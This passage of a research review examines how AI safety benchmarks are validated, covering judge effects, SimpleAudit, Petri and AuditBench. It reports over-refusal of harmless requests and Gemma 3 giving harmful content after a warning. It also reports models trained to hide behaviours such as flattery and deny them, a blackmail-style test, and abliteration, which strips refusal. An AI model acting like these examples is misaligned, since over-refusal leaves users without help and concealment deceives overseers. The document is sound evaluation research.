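|---|---|
| HELM, full average | 0.600 |
| HELM, refusal tests only | 0.511 |
| aiXamine, all nine safety tests | 0.467 |

If mixing constructs hid the agreement, removing BBQ should have raised tau, but tau fell from 0.600 to 0.511. Ten models make 45 pairs, so this fall means that two pairs changed from agreeing to disagreeing. That is too small a change to count as evidence against construct mixing, but it doesn't confirm it either. The aiXamine average does reasonably well here, at 0.467, and none of the ten models is a Qwen.

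One part of the HELM analysis does support the paper. XSTest, which includes safe prompts that a model should answer, correlates at −0.51 with the new safety test, yet HELM averages it with HarmBench and the others. HELM's score therefore combines two constructs that tend to move in opposite directions. The full average still agreed with the new test, so combining such constructs doesn't always destroy a ranking.

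Two of the ten models also don't match. HELM's list includes Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the SSP-Bench scores are for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a comparison this small, two mismatches could easily move tau by more than 0.09.

### How much of the new range comes from the judge?

The new safety test uses gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an OpenAI model built to classify harmful text, as its judge. As a check, the designers had Llama Guard 4 label the same answers, and the two judges ranked the tested models similarly (tau 0.865). The paper concludes that the rankings don't depend on the judge, but the absolute scores do.

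The effect on the scores is very large. The main judge called 75% of answers safe on average, and Llama Guard 4 called 96% safe. aiXamine happens to use Llama Guard 4 for one of its old tests, CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. So for Llama 3.3 70B, three of the four combinations of prompts and judge are available:

| Share of answers labelled safe | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|
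| Old prompts (CatQA) | 97.6% | not published |
| New prompts (SSP-Bench) | 86.3% | 26.3% |

Switching from the old prompts to the new ones lowers the score by 11 points when Llama Guard 4 is the judge, and then replacing Llama Guard 4 with the main judge lowers it by another 60. The main judge may well be the better one, because Llama Guard 4's policy has no categories for manipulation, harassment or toxicity, so it tends to label such answers safe. But the main judge's score on the old prompts is missing, and it would show whether those prompts looked saturated mainly because lenient judges scored them.

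Llama 3.3 70B scores 26.3% in the comparison of judges but 51.7% in the main ranking, although the paper says that the same judge produced both figures. Gemma 3 27B scores 13.5% in the comparison and 85.5% in the main ranking. The paper doesn't explain these differences, though most models keep roughly the same order in both sets of scores. The scores from the judge comparison give exactly the published separation of 0.942, while those in the main ranking give about 0.91. The range of 47.7 points and the quality score therefore seem to describe different sets of results.

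This uncertainty affects the paper's clearest candidate for a real safety weakness, which is in the largest Gemma 3 model. In the main ranking, safety falls from 93.8% for the smallest model in the family to 85.5% for the largest, while the gap in the old average is only 1.1 points. The researchers read answers to a separate set of attack prompts and found that the largest model often gives a warning and then supplies the harmful content in full. Reading the answers is the right kind of check, and the pattern is believable. But the size of the effect is unknown because the largest model has two scores 72 points apart.

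### What agreement with older tests can prove

A tau of 0.67 with the seven refusal tests shows that the new test also measures something close to refusal of harmful requests. It can't show that the new test measures this better, because the comparison treats the old tests as the standard and counts every disagreement with them as an error. If the new test had agreed with them perfectly, it would have measured much the same thing, and anyone who only needed a ranking could have kept using the old tests.

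As with S-Eval, the argument that the new test is an improvement depends on the pairs of models that the two rankings order differently. In aiXamine's scores, the new test and the seven older refusal tests put 157 of the 190 pairs in the same order and 32 in opposite orders, with one tie. Grok 4 is in a large share of the 32. It ranks 9th of 20 models on the older tests, with an average of 98.7%, and 17th on the new one, with 68.6%. Some of these reversals mean little, because the old scores are so close together that a few different answers would change the order. The others might mean that the new test found a weakness, or that its judge marks down harmless answers.

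Dynamic prompts don't settle this, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against assuming that regenerating a test makes it valid. Models that rank as safer on the new benchmark also tend to refuse more harmless requests (a rank correlation of 0.84), the same trade-off that Desai and colleagues found in older benchmarks. Qwen 3.5, for example, refuses nearly all the harmful prompts but also 16% to 21% of the harmless ones. General caution raises scores on both the new test and the old refusal tests, so their results could agree for that reason alone.

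## How can a benchmark be validated without a trusted reference?

Agreement with older benchmarks is weak evidence that a new benchmark is valid if the older ones are in doubt. A team that needs a test for a language or sector nobody has covered may also have no older benchmark to compare with.

Without a trusted reference, researchers can test a safety benchmark on two models whose difference in safety is already known, usually because someone modified one to make the other. In the same way, a new scale can be checked by weighing two objects when one is plainly heavier. If the benchmark gives the two models similar scores, something is wrong with the benchmark or with the pair.

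### Three checks on a Norwegian test

*When No Benchmark Exists* (May 2026) builds on this idea. A benchmark should respond to a known difference in safety. Its scores should depend mainly on the model being tested rather than on the testing apparatus, and should be stable when testers rerun the benchmark.

The researchers applied these checks to their own tool, SimpleAudit, which uses three language models. An auditor plays a user and holds a conversation based on a written scenario, the model under test replies, and a judge rates the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4 (safe). With N scenarios and ratings sᵢ,

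score = 100/(4N) × Σ sᵢ.

The tool also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios rated 0, because the average can hide severe failures. A model that gets 3 on all eight scenarios scores 75. A model that gets 4 on six scenarios and 0 on two also scores 75, but its critical rate is 25%.

To create a known difference, the researchers compared ordinary models with "abliterated" ones, which no longer tend to refuse. They tested both versions of Qwen 3.5 at three sizes on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, with ten runs per combination of models.

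### Separating the two versions

AUROC is another name for the AUC that Desai and colleagues used. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one, with ties counting as half. Ten runs of each version make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means that the ordinary model scored higher in about 98 of them.

Across 12 combinations of judge, auditor and model size, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The lowest value has a wide 95% interval, from 0.71 to 1.00, because it comes from only 20 runs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the judge scored every run 20 points lower. It also doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two versions, and can be 1.00 whether they are 5 points apart or 50.

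These 12 combinations include only the two larger judges, because the researchers excluded the smaller ones for missing too many severe failures. The smallest gave mild ratings to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high, compared with about 10% for the larger judges. The method therefore needs no reference for the models' safety, but it uses GPT-5's ratings as a reference for choosing the judge.

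### Where the variation comes from

The researchers then estimated how much the scores varied with the tested model, the auditor and the judge. For each factor, they calculated

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_residual),

where SS_factor is the variation linked to that factor and SS_residual is the variation that none of the three explains.

| Factor | All six models | Three ordinary models |
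|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |

These figures are not shares of the total, since each column adds up to more than 1. Converting the first column into approximate shares gives 38% for the tested model, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained. (The shares are approximate because the design is unbalanced: small auditors and judges never assessed larger models.)

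Among the ordinary models alone, the same conversion attributes about 50% of the variation to the model and 41% to the auditor and judge together. This comparison is closer to a buyer's choice, and in it the auditor and judge matter almost as much as the model. The three ordinary models differ only in size, so some of the variation between them may reflect capability.

*When No Benchmark Exists* argues that comparing models under one judge removes much of the judge's effect, because a strict judge lowers all their scores. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel this way. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the ordinary models' scores nearly vanished. In *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, an article from Simula, the institute behind the tool, Michael Riegler calls this a "Goldilocks problem", since an auditor that is too weak misses failures and one that is too strong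 makes every model fail.

The analysis doesn't account for the effect of the choice of scenarios, because every model faced the same eight. Another experiment in the paper suggests that this choice matters a lot. Qwen 3.5 27B averaged 16 points higher than Gemma 3 27B on four Norwegian sets of scenarios and 62 points higher on three English sets. The sets differ in topic as well as language, so the cause is unclear.

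### How stable are ten runs?

To test stability, the researchers compared the average of fewer runs with the average of all ten. For ordinary models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. They concluded that the ten-run average is stable to within about one point.

The fall to 0.9 doesn't support this, because the ten-run average includes the same nine runs. Leaving out one run always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3/9 is about 0.9. A much noisier test would show the same ninefold drop.

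The 8.3 figure is more useful. If runs are roughly normally distributed, it implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is within the 6 to 15 points the paper reports for other models on Norwegian scenarios. The average of ten new runs would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two models' averages would have one of about 5. The researchers say ten runs are enough to detect differences of 5 to 20 points, but on eight scenarios a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

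### The same checks on Petri

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. An auditor model puts another model through invented situations, and a judge scores the transcripts on 38 dimensions, such as "concerning" and "admirable". It is meant to discover unexpected behaviour rather than rank models. *When No Benchmark Exists* applied the three checks to the version described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

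"Concerning" passed all three, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every combination. Most of the other dimensions were of little use for comparing models:

- Twenty-one dimensions never or almost never registered anything, and three more registered something but barely differed between models.
- Four responded only to the loss of refusal, four only to model size, and six to both. "Concerning" is among the six, so it partly follows capability.

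"Admirable" failed the second check because its scores depended at least as much on the judge as on the tested model, so the checks can reject a measure. But finding one good measure among 38 after seeing the results is easier than choosing it in advance, so a designer who picks a measure this way should confirm it on new models.

The result also applies only to the researchers' set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving Petri's auditor a codebase to work with sometimes reduced the behaviour the auditor was trying to elicit. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, this should keep the tool independent of any AI lab.

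### Choosing a model for a public agency

The researchers then used SimpleAudit as a Norwegian public agency might, to compare the Norwegian model Borealis with Google's Gemma 3 on 36 scenarios. These are the differences between the 27-billion-parameter versions, in points, calculated as Borealis minus Gemma:

| Scenarios | Score (higher is safer) | Critical rate (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | +6.0 | −7.5 |
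| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Norwegian language | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis looks safer overall and in three categories. On language scenarios, it has a slightly higher score but more critical failures, so which model looks safer depends on the category and the measure. Neither model looks safe, since even Borealis scored 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15.3% of conversations.

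The language result is weak evidence of a reversal. The published figures are consistent with eight language scenarios run ten times each, which would make 3.8 points equal to three conversations out of 80. The overall gap of 6.0 points is stronger evidence, at about 2.7 times its standard error from rerun noise, although a different set of scenarios might change it. The three checks had also covered only eight safety and legal scenarios and only Qwen models. The researchers say that changing any component, including the scenarios, creates a new instrument.

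### Why an extreme difference proves little

Abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse, makes the model so much less safe that almost any list of harmful requests should detect the difference. Suppose an ordinary model scores 99% on a saturated benchmark and its abliterated version scores 20%. The benchmark would separate the two with an AUROC of 1.00, but it still couldn't rank two good models that score 98% and 99%. Failing this check is therefore strong evidence against a benchmark, while passing it is only weak evidence in its favour.

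The check also covers only refusal, as *When No Benchmark Exists* acknowledges, so it provides no evidence about whether a benchmark detects deception, bias or bad medical advice. The ten runs per version repeat tests of the same model, so the evidence comes from three pairs of models in one family. The researchers leave local experts to judge construct validity for a particular use.

A program that refuses every request would also do well on this check. Designers could therefore add a second pair, an ordinary model and a version made to refuse too much, and require that the over-cautious version not score higher. This proposal suits only benchmarks that claim to measure more than refusal.

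Other researchers have created known differences through instructions. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested *Bloom*, a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour, by comparing Claude models with and without a system prompt that gave them a quirk. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers had to read the transcripts to discover that the model promoted itself about as often without the prompt, so that pair lacked the intended difference.

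*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) checked a multiple-choice test of misalignment by prompting GPT-5.2 in two ways, and found an even larger difference. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to choose as a misaligned model would. This shows that a capable model can recognise the intended answers, but it doesn't show that the test detects a model that hides its aims.

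### Subtler differences

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much harder set of known cases. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An investigator model examined each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 30.9% when it also had summaries of Petri's transcripts.

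This doesn't contradict Petri's near-perfect AUROC on abliterated models, because naming a hidden behaviour is harder than scoring one model worse than another. Sheshadri and colleagues also used an earlier version of Petri, with default scenarios that mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. But the comparison shows that a tool's success with an obvious difference is weak evidence that it will succeed with subtle ones. A benchmark designer could test sensitivity to subtle differences directly by checking whether each altered model scores worse than the original on the behaviour it was trained to have.

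Training a model to show a planted behaviour can damage its other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two altered models that each showed a planted behaviour 71% of the time, and found that one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. The paper is about research into models' internal workings, but the problem applies equally to benchmarks. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that existing altered models follow instructions less well than the originals.

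A judge can mistake damage to a model's capabilities for a lack of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on multiple-choice science questions. The model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe. A benchmark could distinguish such a model from the original without detecting any harmful behaviour. Designers should therefore check that an altered model still does well on capability tests and writes coherent answers.

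### Graded series and training checkpoints

A series of models with increasing amounts of a harmful behaviour would be a more demanding test than a single pair. This is a proposal for safety benchmarks, but *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) used a similar method in another field. Experts sorted 40 prompts into four ordered groups of ten, according to how much basis there was for relying on a model's recommendation. A trend test then checked whether the models' own ratings followed that order. The test works like AUROC extended to several groups, and here it compared 600 pairs of prompts. The ratings followed the expected order for five of six models.

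One way to build such a series would be to adapt a method that Wang, Bau and Wallace use to repair damaged models. They average an altered model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered.

At q = 0 the result is the original model, and at q = 1 it is the altered one. A designer could test versions with q at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and check that the benchmark's scores worsen with each increase in q. The behaviour may not increase evenly with q, so people would first have to read samples of each version's answers and confirm the order.

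Successive checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can settle a disagreement between safety benchmarks only if evidence from outside the benchmarks establishes which checkpoints are safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on harmless tasks and scored them on four safety benchmarks after each of five passes through the data, though not to validate the benchmarks. Harmful answers generally became more common at first and then less common, so a later checkpoint wasn't reliably safer or less safe than an earlier one. The benchmarks also disagreed. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly safer than the original according to SORRY-Bench and less safe according to BeaverTails-Intent.

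Checkpoints from safety training might be easier to rank by safety, but more training doesn't always make a model safer. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling a blackmail test, the model improved on that test but not on broader audits. A similar series of checkpoints could be used to check whether a benchmark measures general safety, since such a benchmark shouldn't show a large gain from such narrow training.

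### Expert labels

Experts can judge whether an answer would hurt someone, which neither a known pair of models nor a second model judge can establish. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with two clinicians on 50 answers. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so adding judges made the verdicts more consistent but did not make them match that clinician's standard.

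Experts may also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 answers about mental health. Their agreement coefficients were between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum acceptable value of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different views of good care rather than carelessness.

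The result was much better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of a test for chatbots' replies to people at risk of suicide. Agreement among the clinicians fell by only 0.01, to 0.76, when GPT-4o's ratings were included. The two studies used different conversations and rating scales, so the difference in results may come from the rubrics, the conversations or the raters.

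Where experts disagree, designers could rank the models separately under each expert's labels. A ranking that holds under all of them is much more convincing than one based on a majority vote. SimpleAudit's developers want labels of this kind for their own tool. In *SimpleAudit*, their funding request on Manifund, they call judge reliability the weakest part of such tools and propose having two people label each of 500 conversations.

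### Incident records

Incident records can show that a harm occurs outside the laboratory. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and more in 2025. Designers can compare these cases with their test categories to find harms that the benchmark omits. They should set some cases aside for this check, because incidents that inspired the prompts can't be independent evidence that the prompts cover the right harms.

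Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking models. Databases record a few hundred cases a year across all kinds of AI systems, so few involve any one model, and popular products attract more reports. Suppose model A has 30 recorded incidents in 3 billion conversations and model B has 10 in 200 million. A has three times as many incidents, but B's rate is five times A's. Companies rarely publish the number of conversations needed to calculate such rates, and some harms, such as a user quietly following bad medical advice, may never reach a database.
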